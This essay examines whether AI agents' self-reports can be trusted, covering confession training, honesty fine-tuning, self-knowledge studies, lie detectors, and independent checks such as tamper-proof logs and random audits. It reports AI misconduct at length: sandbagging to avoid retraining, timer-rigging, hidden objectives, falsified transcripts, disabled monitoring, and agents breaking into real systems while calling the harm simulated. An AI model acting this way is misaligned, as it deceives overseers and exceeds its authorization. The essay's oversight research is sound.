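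This changes the agent's incentives. In the earlier model of false claims, an agent that admitted failure gave up the reward for apparent success, *R*. Here it keeps *R* either way. Suppose an accepted confession earns 1, the grader accepts an honest admission with probability *a*, and it accepts a false denial with probability *d*. An agent that cheated then earns on average

- *R* + *a* if it admits cheating
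- *R* + *d* if it denies cheating.

Admitting pays whenever *a* is greater than *d*, even if the grader makes many mistakes.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect *a* to be greater. A model might have a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of passing by tricking the tests. Training will then favor the trick. But a model that used the trick can easily show the grader how it worked, and checking one specific admission is much easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. Admitting the trick is therefore safer than denying it, even if a denial would succeed half the time.

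OpenAI applies the confession's reward only to the text of the confession, to avoid encouraging the model to cheat so that it has something easy to confess. However, the same weights produce both the confession and the work it describes, so training one could still affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an alternative that trains a small set of added weights for honest reporting and keeps them switched off while the main model works.

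The separation also has to last through later training. If a developer used confessions to decide which answers to penalize, admitting a fault would again lead to a penalty.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess to bad behavior, and gave it tasks designed to provoke some. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, which quotes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, the model had to write code that solved a math problem faster than any code could. It set the timer to zero, then confessed to doing so. In the other, it was given ten simple math questions and warned that it would be wiped and retrained if it got more than half right. It deliberately answered five incorrectly, and confessed to that too.

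### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI's headline result is a "false negative" rate of 4.4%, averaged across its tests. This is the chance that the model misbehaved and then did not confess. It is easy to mistake for the share of misbehavior that went unconfessed, which is

4.4% ÷ (share of cases in which the model misbehaved).

The model failed to confess to 22% of its misbehavior if it misbehaved in 20% of cases, and to about 7% if it misbehaved in 60%.

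According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news article about the research, the model confessed to its misbehavior at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations. It therefore confessed less than half the time in the other one, which the average does not show.

The article also gives separate figures for five tests of hallucination:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
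| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These shares add up to only 95.3%, so rates based on them are approximate. The model failed to confess to about 7% of its hallucinations (2.9 out of 42.1). It also confessed to a hallucination in about 21% of cases where there was none (11.0 out of 53.2).

A confession was therefore about 4.5 times as likely after a hallucination as after a sound answer, while a clean report was about 11.5 times as likely after a sound answer as after a hallucination. The clean report is the stronger evidence here, which reverses the usual pattern. When an agent confesses readily, its clean reports become stronger evidence of success and its confessions become weaker evidence of failure.

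Suppose the owner's agent confessed at these rates but hallucinated in only 5% of its answers. About 99.5% of its clean reports would be true, but only about 19% of its confessions would be. The confessions would still give her a useful list of answers to check, since they would catch most of the hallucinations, but a confession alone wouldn't establish that the agent had hallucinated.

### An experiment with a weak grader

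OpenAI also tested whether confessions stay honest when the grader is easy to fool. The model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weaker model that was bad at counting graded both the answers and the confessions. During training, the main model learned to write the required word count after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words, and the grader became worse at spotting failures. In one example, the model labelled the opening sentence of a chef's letter "(12)", then admitted in its confession that the sentence did not appear to have 12 words. By the end of training, the model confessed to nearly 100% of its failures.

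This supports the argument that admitting a trick is easier than defending it, but OpenAI did not compare the model with a copy trained against the same weak grader without rewards for confessing. Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic also studies honesty training, suspects that such a copy would have become better at confessing anyway, because learning a trick may help a model recognize it. Barak expects that its confessions would not have improved.

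On a personal blog, abhishuoza describes a small reproduction with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Confessions became more honest with training, and stayed honest when the instructions included a warning that failed answers would count against the model. But under instructions to always report full compliance, the model confessed to only about 3% of its failures. The reproduction doesn't test OpenAI's claim about weak graders, because its confession grader was a program that counted the words correctly.

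### Whether the training improves honesty

Marks questioned whether confession training had made OpenAI's model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and the tests gave it reasons to misbehave but little reason to lie when asked about it afterwards. He first suggested that the model might simply have learned what the confession grader rewarded. Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, replied that the tests used a different grader, which checked only whether the confession described the specific misbehavior. Marks then dropped that explanation and proposed instead that the training had made confessions more thorough.

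Wu thought this might be right, though he didn't rule out that honesty had improved. His team had looked for confessions that deliberately left something out and found none, before or after training. He also reported that false confessions rose slightly on some tests, as one would expect if the model had become more inclined to list possible faults.

The follow-up by Barak and colleagues is compatible with both views. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had broken a particular instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. Results appeared to get worse on the test that gave the model a reason to underperform, but in most of the apparent misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers without saying it had done so to avoid the threatened consequence. That admission is enough for someone checking the answers, but it leaves out the motive, which someone judging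 the model's alignment would need.

More thorough confessions help people decide whether to accept an agent's work. But to find out whether training can make a dishonest agent honest, researchers need a test in which the untrained model lies when questioned.

### From factual errors to hidden objectives

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly. The researchers call this self-report fine-tuning.

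They then gave the model four long tasks, each with a secret objective in its instructions and an order not to reveal it. In one, it had to book travel for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines flights, despite much higher prices. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, and has a maximum of 1. The untrained model always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. When the model had no hidden objective, it falsely confessed to one at most 1% of the time.

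Further questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task, compared with none from the untrained model. Starting with a multiple-choice question worked better than asking openly about a secret objective, which led to more denials and refusals.

The training had to include the wrong answers as well as the admissions. When Li and colleagues inserted the errors into the conversations and trained the model only to admit them, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives. The untrained model already answered such questions about its errors correctly 99% of the time, so there was little dishonesty to correct. Training it to give false answers, without training the admissions, lowered that figure to 72%. Marks concludes that honesty training works only where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. His group's training raised average honesty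 from 27% to 52% across five tests, three of which used models that researchers had trained to lie. But an honesty-only output, similar to OpenAI's, did no better than ordinary honesty training.

There are two main reasons not to expect results this good elsewhere. First, the model could read its secret objective in its instructions, whereas an agent might be unable to describe a goal it picked up during training. Second, the model had been ordered to keep the objective secret, so it may have confessed partly because the fine-tuning made it less obedient in general. The rate at which it followed system instructions over conflicting user requests fell from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues doubt that reduced obedience explains most of the effect, but they recommend tests in which an honest answer breaks no instruction.

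Researchers are also looking for test cases they did not build themselves. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests honesty training and requests for confessions on models that their developers had already censored.

The fine-tuned model in *Spilling the Beans* pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before fine-tuning, and admitted them only when questioned. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) instead trains agents to flag their covert misbehavior as it happens. This greatly reduced undetected misbehavior in its tests, and combining it with an outside monitor gave the most reliable protection.

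### Errors nobody noticed and faults that never existed

None of these methods can make an agent admit a mistake it has not noticed. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from unnoticed mistakes or ambiguous instructions. In abhishuoza's experiments, most false confessions disappeared when the models had to number every word before reporting, which suggests that the models had not counted the words before.

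Li and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on hard questions that it consistently got wrong. Training it to call its answers false, although it apparently believed them, mostly removed the benefit. Training it to call them true restored much of the benefit. The training seems to teach a model to report what it believes, so its reports can be only as accurate as its beliefs.

The honesty grader has a similar problem. OpenAI's confession grader rewards a structured account supported by evidence. It works without a record of whether the model broke an instruction, so developers can use the method on almost any training task. OpenAI assumes that a truthful account is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one. That is plausible when the agent rigged a timer, because the evidence is in the code, but less plausible for a literature review, where an agent that skipped a third of the papers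 could write a believable account of reading them. Unless the grader can see which files the agent opened, *d* may be as large as *a*, in which case the agent has no incentive to admit the gap.

Graders can also mistake honest reports for lies. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tested whether language models could use a verified record to tell the two apart. Qwen 32B correctly identified 93% to 94% of lies but only 76% to 84% of honest reports. The larger Qwen 72B correctly identified just 42% to 62% of honest reports. A grader with this bias would reward agents for admitting faults they did not have.

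Some models confess falsely without any such training. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested models with questions about four traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to each trait in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, and two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a model that gave a detailed, sinister confession even though it had no implanted flaw. The details largely followed from the question.

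Pressure from the questioner can have the same effect. Lowering the Bar's *ChatGPT Confesses to a Crime It Didn’t Commit* describes how Paul Heaton, who directs a criminal-justice center at Penn Law School, accused ChatGPT of hacking. ChatGPT denied it, even after he hinted that confessing would help. Falsely claiming to have heard from someone at OpenAI worked much better. An owner who suspects her agent of skipping tests will learn more by asking which tests it ran than by telling it she knows it cheated.

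### Released models in 2026

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues wrote that they wanted to test confessions at a larger scale, and that the method could be used in all the tasks on which OpenAI trains its production models. It is uncertain whether OpenAI has since done this for a released model. Such training is still needed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though they still did so rarely. In September, The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed six new incidents of concerning behavior, including some in which systems hid errors.

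Reading a model's written reasoning is the main alternative to asking for a confession, and it may be getting less reliable. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Confessions could help, since OpenAI found that they still worked when the model had answered without written reasoning. But they are not yet a full substitute. In an early comparison by Barak and colleagues, monitors that used confessions often did worse than monitors that read the reasoning, although many of those tests measured the influence of hints rather than misbehavior. A confession also follows a fixed format, so it can miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

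The GPT-5.6 models did poorly in OverclaimBench, but this does not show whether confessions would work on long jobs. Smyth and colleagues judged the agents' ordinary reports, while OpenAI's method asks the agent for a separate account. A direct test would be to ask for a confession after each OverclaimBench review and compare it with the list of unread files.

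## What self-reports show about alignment

A confession can reveal that an agent cheated on a particular task. People who rely on agents usually want to know more broadly whether the agent is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its principals want by means they accept. An agent's principals are the people it acts for, such as the shop's owner and the developer whose rules the agent should follow. Alignment also includes how the agent would act in situations that have not come up yet.

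### Identical records from different agents

Suppose four shops give their agents the same 100 goals. Six of the goals require access to the payroll system, which the agents do not have. Every agent reports its results truthfully.

| Agent | How it worked | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Asked the owner for access and got it | 100 |
| Uses forbidden means | Took an administrator's password | 100 |
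| Behaves well only while watched | Asked for access because it expected the owner to check | 100 |
| Aligned, but blocked | Asked for access while the owner was away, and waited | 94 |

Three of the agents have identical records, so nobody can tell them apart by a count of 100. The owner could identify the agent that took a password from a log of password use, but no log would identify the agent that behaves well only while watched, because it has done nothing wrong so far. Its misalignment lies in what it would do if it expected nobody to check, so the owner could see it only by giving the agent a task it believed nobody would check.

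The agent that waited has the lowest count of goals achieved because it respected the limit on its access. An owner who chose agents by that count would prefer the one that took the password.

### From a good report to an aligned agent

Instead of counting goals, the owner could ask her agent about its conduct. If it answers that it follows her instructions and would never use a password without permission, she might conclude that it is aligned. Her conclusion relies on four premises:

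1. The agent knows how it behaves.
2. It says what it knows.
3. Its behavior so far is a good guide to its behavior in new situations, including when nobody is watching.
4. A misaligned agent would have given a different answer.

Researchers have tested the first premise directly, and honesty training aims to make the second true. The third is a problem for outside tests as well as self-reports, since no set of tests covers every situation.

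The fourth premise is the weakest. Even if most agents describe themselves accurately and honestly, a misaligned agent is the most likely exception. It might hide what it does, sincerely consider its means acceptable, or be unaware of its own goal. *Did you lie?* considers it likely that training could produce a model with misaligned goals that is too unaware of its goals to report them, even if it were honest.

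Some invented numbers show how much depends on this premise. Suppose the owner thinks her agent is 90% likely to be aligned, and that 99% of aligned agents and 95% of misaligned ones would give a reassuring answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, so a reassuring answer raises her confidence only from 90% to 90.4%. An admission of misconduct would shift her estimate much more, raising the probability that the agent is misaligned from 10% to about 36%, because a misaligned agent is five times as likely to make one.

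### Whether models can describe their own behavior

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models' self-knowledge by asking them to predict their own behavior. Its nine evaluations covered behaviors such as giving in to pushback, reward hacking and lying under pressure, each across a range of conditions. In the pushback evaluation, the conditions were academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected.

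They then asked each model to predict its rate in every condition, and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the rates perfectly, and 0 would mean they did not track them at all. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback, whatever the subject.

The table gives averages across the evaluations and 12 model setups from six developers.

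| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, given its own results in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same results | +0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | +0.35 |
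| Other models' measured behavior | +0.53 |

Other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own description did (+0.35 against +0.24). Part of that advantage may come from averaging, since the +0.35 combines several models' answers, whose random errors partly cancel out. A fairer comparison uses each model's answers separately. These correlated +0.27 with the model's own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior. If the models had been introspecting, their answers should have matched their own behavior clearly better than that of other models.

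In some of the evaluations, models behaved so similarly that there was little for any of them to know about itself. But they differed a great deal in the two evaluations based on the customer-service tasks in tau2-bench, and their self-reports still correlated just +0.01 and +0.08 with their behavior when the models were given only a description of the situation. These low correlations may partly reflect the difficulty of predicting a long interaction.

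Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models' self-reports mostly describe how AI assistants behave in general. Such descriptions can be useful, but they are likely to be least accurate for an unusual model, such as the misaligned agent an owner worries she has.

Using the word "you" changed the models' answers, mainly by making them more flattering. In six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar found that the self-reports of three leading models were not clearly better than those of smaller models, although their data could not rule out a small improvement.

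Earlier studies often gave models personality questionnaires written for people, so a mismatch between a model's answers and its behavior might only have shown that human traits are the wrong ones to ask about. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested 25 models with 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. Separately, 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary responses.

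The models described themselves very consistently, but the average correlation between their self-descriptions and the human ratings was only 0.09. For caution, the correlation was −0.14, even though the human ratings of caution were the most reliable of any trait. The correlation for wordiness was higher, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the true value could still be zero.

Contreras also had LLM judges rate the responses. Models' self-descriptions of how well they adapt to and engage with users correlated 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings and 0.18 with human ratings. The evidence for this difference is a single test that only just reached statistical significance. If the difference is real, a developer who checked a model's self-description against LLM judges' ratings could find support for it that human ratings would not provide.

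*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for agents. It had models carry out 86 everyday tasks and classified their behavior on 23 aspects, such as when they asked questions and whether they stated their assumptions. The way models handled conflicting user requirements bears directly on alignment. Most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered an alternative, whereas Qwen's and Google's models more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear.

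Song and colleagues then gave 14 of the models a multiple-choice question about their typical behavior on each aspect. The models picked their own most common behavior 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Scores ranged from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A model could beat random guessing simply by describing a typical assistant. When the researchers built a profile of a model from only a tenth of the tasks, they could match it to the same model's profile on the remaining tasks about 80% of the time, so the poor self-reports do not mean that the models lacked stable habits.

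*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compares what models say about their advice with the advice they give. In one scenario, a user had five minutes to book a trip to Iceland but had not checked their work schedule or savings. Grok 4 said to book it, while every human rater preferred to wait. For the comparison with self-reports, the researchers used only scenarios on which people disagreed, so that a model would not choose an option merely because it was obviously right.

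All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of a seven-point impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option in more than half of the scenarios. These measures are not directly comparable, because the middle of the scale need not correspond to recommending the impulsive option half the time. Stronger evidence of a mismatch is that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict which of them would give more impulsive advice. However, the study tested advice to users, and an agent might recommend a risk that it would not take itself.

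### When stated preferences do predict behavior

Self-descriptions are sometimes useful. Blandfort and Pawar cite five earlier studies, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute, that found stated preferences or values predicted behavior in particular settings. They object that these studies lacked a baseline that predicts behavior without asking the model. If nearly every model says it would refuse a request and nearly every model does, the self-reports predict behavior correctly but don't show how any one model differs from the others.

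The results also contain some exceptions. Self-reports from models that had seen the exact test questions added a little information beyond what other models' behavior already showed, mainly on pushback and demographic bias. Asking a model in which of two situations it would be more likely to misbehave gave a correlation of +0.22, compared with +0.04 for asking it to state a rate. The comparison may have worked better because it doesn't require the model to admit to any particular amount of misconduct.

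Training can also teach a model to describe itself. Four models trained on records of their own behavior learned to predict it, but the training also changed how they behaved. Their new self-descriptions partly matched their behavior before the training.

An owner may learn something about how her agent will handle ordinary requests by asking it. Its answer to whether it would break a rule deserves less weight, because that question invites self-flattery and concerns the rare case in which her agent differs from others.

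### Direct questions about hidden objectives

In *Did you lie?*, researchers trained 13 models to behave badly and deny it. Among them, the models had seven kinds of hidden behavior. Some deliberately did badly on math questions in English but not in other languages. Others invented academic citations or gave uncritical praise to users who seemed to work at Anthropic.

The denials were expected, because the researchers trained the models to give them. But they show that the fourth premise can fail, since fine-tuning on a few thousand examples was enough to produce models that gave false reassurance about their own conduct. It remains uncertain how often ordinary training does this by accident.

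To make sure that the models were lying rather than repeating a learned sentence, the researchers kept only the runs in which a model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the behavior it then denied. They also disguised math problems in words, for example as a hedge fund's interview puzzle. The models trained to do badly at math reasoned about underperforming on 94% of these questions.

They then tested four lie detectors, scoring them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Two detectors used the model's internal activity, and a third used its answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. On lies the model was prompted to tell, these three had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained lies, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

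The fourth detector, an LLM judge that read the model's reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That score overstates the judge's general accuracy, because the researchers had selected runs in which the reasoning revealed the lie. No one had trained the models to evade the detectors, which would have been a harder test. *Did you lie?* concludes that such detectors might be useful alongside other methods but cannot justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal.

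The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in *Spilling the Beans* was far more forthcoming about its objectives, but its developers had only told it to keep them secret, not trained it to deny them.

### Misaligned without concealment

In practice, an AI agent can be honest or aligned without being both. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to it.

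In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic judged the models misaligned because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and kept pursuing their task when this could cause harm. But it found no attempt to hide evidence of their actions. The models pursued the goals people had given them throughout, so the misalignment was in the methods they used.

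An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for ending the task did not work, and the model tried to end it seven more times during the run, breaking into outside machines between attempts. A record of goals achieved would not count its attempts to stop.

These models' statements can be unreliable even when the models aren't concealing anything. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When the researchers paused the transcript and asked whether its actions might cause real harm, it acknowledged that they might 13% of the time, or 27% if the researchers described its answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56% of cases and insisted that everything was simulated. In those cases, at least one of the two answers cannot have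 been an honest report of its beliefs, although Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

The statements also misled people and software. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the harm was not real.

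Claude Opus 4.7 shows how a misaligned agent could sincerely give a reassuring answer. It recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the exercise covered that company, because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. When asked whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it extended to a real company's live systems, the model always conceded that it did not have permission. Similarly, the shop's owner would learn more by asking her agent who gave it a password than whether it follows the rules.

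Admitting a fault doesn't guarantee better behavior either. Anthropic showed newer models the three transcripts up to key decisions and let them continue. Claude Opus 5 almost always admitted that the earlier reasoning was biased, but in one of the transcripts it almost never held back. The test was artificial because Opus 5 was continuing another model's work. In a simulated version of the exercise that had gone worst, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

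An agent can also give a false report of conduct that may have been benign. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described an agent that falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behavior.

### Overclaiming as misalignment or poor workmanship

Greenblatt counts overselling as misalignment, while some of his critics attribute part of it to lack of skill. Under the definition used here, either could be right about a particular report. The agent's owner wants an accurate account of the work. If the agent could give her one but gives a rosier one, it is not doing what she wants, even if it never planned to deceive her. If it has honestly lost track of which files it opened, the inaccuracy reflects a lack of skill instead.

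One can reasonably object to calling exaggerated reports "misalignment," because the word suggests hidden goals and more serious misconduct. An agent that overstates how much it has read might still handle passwords carefully. But Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards, and its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. A small fault in a report doesn't prove that larger ones exist, but it would be unwise to assume that the fault will stay small.

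To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to change what the agent sees and check whether its behavior changes. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation. The middle columns of the table give rough predictions for an agent that is merely bad at its job and for one whose drive to finish distorts what it says or does.

| Test | Poor workmanship | Misalignment | Result for Mythos 5 |
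|---|---|---|---|
| Show fresh copies each piece of evidence separately | They misread it too | They read it correctly | Copies saw signs of a real system in 79% of tool results, but the original clearly did so in about 1% of its actions |
| Make the evidence clearer | Statements and actions both change | Statements change, actions do not | At one decision, statements that the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45% |
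| Describe the answer as private | No change | More admissions | Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% |
| Repeat the limits of the task | The agent stops | The agent continues | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, and 40% if it came three turns earlier |

Lack of ability does not easily explain the first three results. A long transcript might distract a competent agent, but distraction alone should not make it misread the evidence so consistently in favour of continuing. The response to the reminders fits poor workmanship better, since an agent determined to carry on would have ignored them. Mythos 5 also abandoned its original method of uploading the package when told unambiguously that the system was real. These results suggest a strong bias towards finishing the task rather than a settled intention to cause harm.

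The same approach would work on an agent that claims to have reviewed every file. Besides questioning copies of the agent, researchers could show it a running count of unread files just before its final report. If the false claims then stopped, carelessness would be the better explanation, and the harness could display the count from then on. If the agent saw that files were unread and still claimed to have read them all, its report would be misaligned in the sense used here.

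Smyth and colleagues did not try this on OverclaimBench, so it is unclear what their agents would have written if the gap had been impossible to miss.

Whether an agent knowingly misreports what it has read matters most when its owner is deciding what else to let it do, because an agent that does so may also misreport how it got a password.

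## How to check an agent's claims independently

If the shop's owner can check her agent's work herself, the agent's account of it matters much less, and she can decide whether to accept the work without settling whether the agent is careless or dishonest. Few checks are completely independent of the agent in practice, but she can ask four questions to judge how independent a check is.

### Four questions about a check

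Suppose the agent reports that it has fixed the tax bug. The table gives a weak and a strong answer to each question.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the check? | The agent, after finishing its repair | The owner, before the agent started |
| Who holds the data? | The agent, which can edit the order log | The payment company, which recorded each charge |
| What does the agent learn from the result? | Every test order and its score | Only whether the owner accepted the work |
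| Who gains from a good score? | The company that sells the agent | Nobody involved in the check |

One weak answer to these questions can ruin a check. For example, people wrote the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the exploit still worked by tampering with the environment where the tests ran. The third question matters most when an agent makes many attempts, which is why SEAL told its agents only whether it had accepted each version.

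A check can do well on all four questions and still be inaccurate, because the owner may have written a bad test herself. Every check also takes her time or money.

### End-state checks written before the run

A good check for the tax bug takes a few minutes to write. Before the agent starts, the owner writes down the correct tax for three test orders: an ordinary purchase, one paid for with a gift card, and one from a customer who is exempt from sales tax. When the agent has finished, she places the orders and compares the payment company's records with her figures. She is less likely to lower her standard after reading a persuasive closing message because she wrote down the right answers in advance.

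When the end state and the transcript disagree, a checker should rely on the end state, because an agent can fake the transcript more easily. *Veritas* (Zhang et al.) follows this rule and also labels a requirement "unchecked" if the available evidence can't settle it. For example, the owner's test orders can't show whether the agent asked permission before using a password, so she should record that requirement as unchecked.

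The owner should also test her check. Her test orders should fail on the unrepaired shop and pass on a copy that a programmer has repaired by hand. They should fail again if the programmer then removes the gift-card part of the repair. Zhang and colleagues test benchmarks in a similar way, and their system rewrites any test that passes before an agent has done any work.

End-state checks are good at catching false successes and take little effort to repeat, but they miss whatever their designer didn't anticipate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found an example when it reviewed its own agent evaluations in 2025. In one security task, the agent had to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with random data instead, and the automatic check recorded a success because the server had stopped responding.

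A passing result is also weak evidence that the work is good. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

### Matching claims to the transcript

Some actions an agent claims to have taken leave no trace in the end state. If an agent says it read all 240 proofs, or tested its repair before delivering it, a reviewer has to look for those steps in the transcript. This is slow when the transcript is long, because the few relevant lines may be hundreds of steps apart.

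*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool for tracing an agent's claims back to the evidence. The tool runs alongside the agent and copies the transcript unchanged. A language model then groups the records into steps and adds labelled links between them, showing, for example, that a command produced a file or that a test checked a change. A reviewer can start from the agent's closing message and follow the links back to the supporting files and commands.

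In one of two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analyzing networks, to find the shortest path through a series of points in a given order. In its final status, the agent reported one passing test run. The trace showed that the first tests had covered only the path itself. The agent had then looked at how the library treats missing points, added a safeguard and tested that separately. From the trace, a reviewer could see which test supported which part of the claim.

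The tool takes its evidence from the session's records, not from the working agent's description of what it did. But the model that adds the links can get them wrong. Kim and colleagues treat the links as an aid and keep the original records visible next to them. They give no figures for how often the links are right.

Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, measured errors in a related task. Their system compared 2,335 written claims with evidence and flagged some for review. It flagged 88% of the claims for which the evidence was missing, mixed or contradictory, but also 33% of the claims that the evidence supported. The claims came from fact-checking collections, so the rates may differ for reports on agents' work.

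At those rates, the system is about 2.7 times as likely to flag an unsupported claim as a supported one. If an agent's report contained 20 claims and two were unsupported, the system would flag about eight on average, usually including both unsupported ones. The agent's owner would still have to check the flagged claims herself, but not all 20.

Shortening the transcript saves money but loses evidence. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tested condensed records of agents' computer sessions. A model looking for attacks scored 0.90 with the full log and 0.77 with a narrative record about an eighth as long. The missing evidence was mostly in file contents and command output. When a condensed record also included every action that changed something, the score rose to about 0.86, but the record was almost as long as the log.

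### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

A transcript is useful evidence only if the agent can't rewrite it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated after a security incident at OpenAI.

The harness should write the record and store it where the agent has no permission to change it. *Assay* (2026) describes a file of claims and evidence about a software project. Each entry carries a code computed from its contents and a secret key. In a supervised setup, the process that runs the agent's tool calls holds the key, and the agent never sees it. If the agent altered an entry, the code would therefore no longer match. To correct a claim, the software adds a new entry that names the old one, and both stay in the file.

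*Assay* also tracks whether evidence is out of date. If an agent runs its tests on Monday and edits the program on Tuesday, Monday's result no longer supports the claim that the program works. The software can block a change until there is up-to-date, reviewed evidence for it.

Protected records reveal tampering but not events that nobody logged, like the fourth email in Zhao and colleagues' example. They also take effort to set up, and full logs may contain customers' private data. A small shop may find it easier to use records that other companies already keep, such as the payment company's list of charges or the email provider's list of sent messages.

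For a few simple rules, blocking a forbidden action is better than looking for it afterwards. If the owner never wants the agent to issue a refund above $500, software between the agent and the payment system can block such requests. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) argues that such a gate can enforce a prohibition exactly, whereas most methods of reviewing a run provide weaker evidence.

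### Auditing a random sample

An agent that works for a month can claim to have achieved more goals than anyone has time to check. If it claims 100 and each takes 20 minutes to check, the full list would take about 33 hours, but an auditor could check 30 of them in ten hours.

The auditor waits until the agent has submitted its list, then picks 30 of the 100 goals at random and finds that six of the claims are false. The other 24 are true, which is 80% of the sample, so the best estimate is that the agent achieved 80 of its goals.

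A different random sample would have given a different answer. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.073,

or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval suited to small samples, the Wilson interval, runs from about 63 to 90 achieved goals. If auditors used this method many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true number. So the audit gives good evidence that the claim of 100 is wrong, but it can't distinguish an agent that achieved 70 goals from one that achieved 85.

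Even if the sample contains no false claims, the full list may still have some. If 10% of the claims on a long list were false, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). When a sample contains no false claims, a common rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the sample size to get an approximate 95% upper limit on the share of false claims in the full list. For a sample of 30, that limit is 10%. The approximation is close to the exact limit except for small samples.

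| Claims checked, none of them false | Share of a long list that could still be false |
|---|---|
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 30 | Up to 10% |
| 100 | Up to 3% |
| 300 | Up to 1% |

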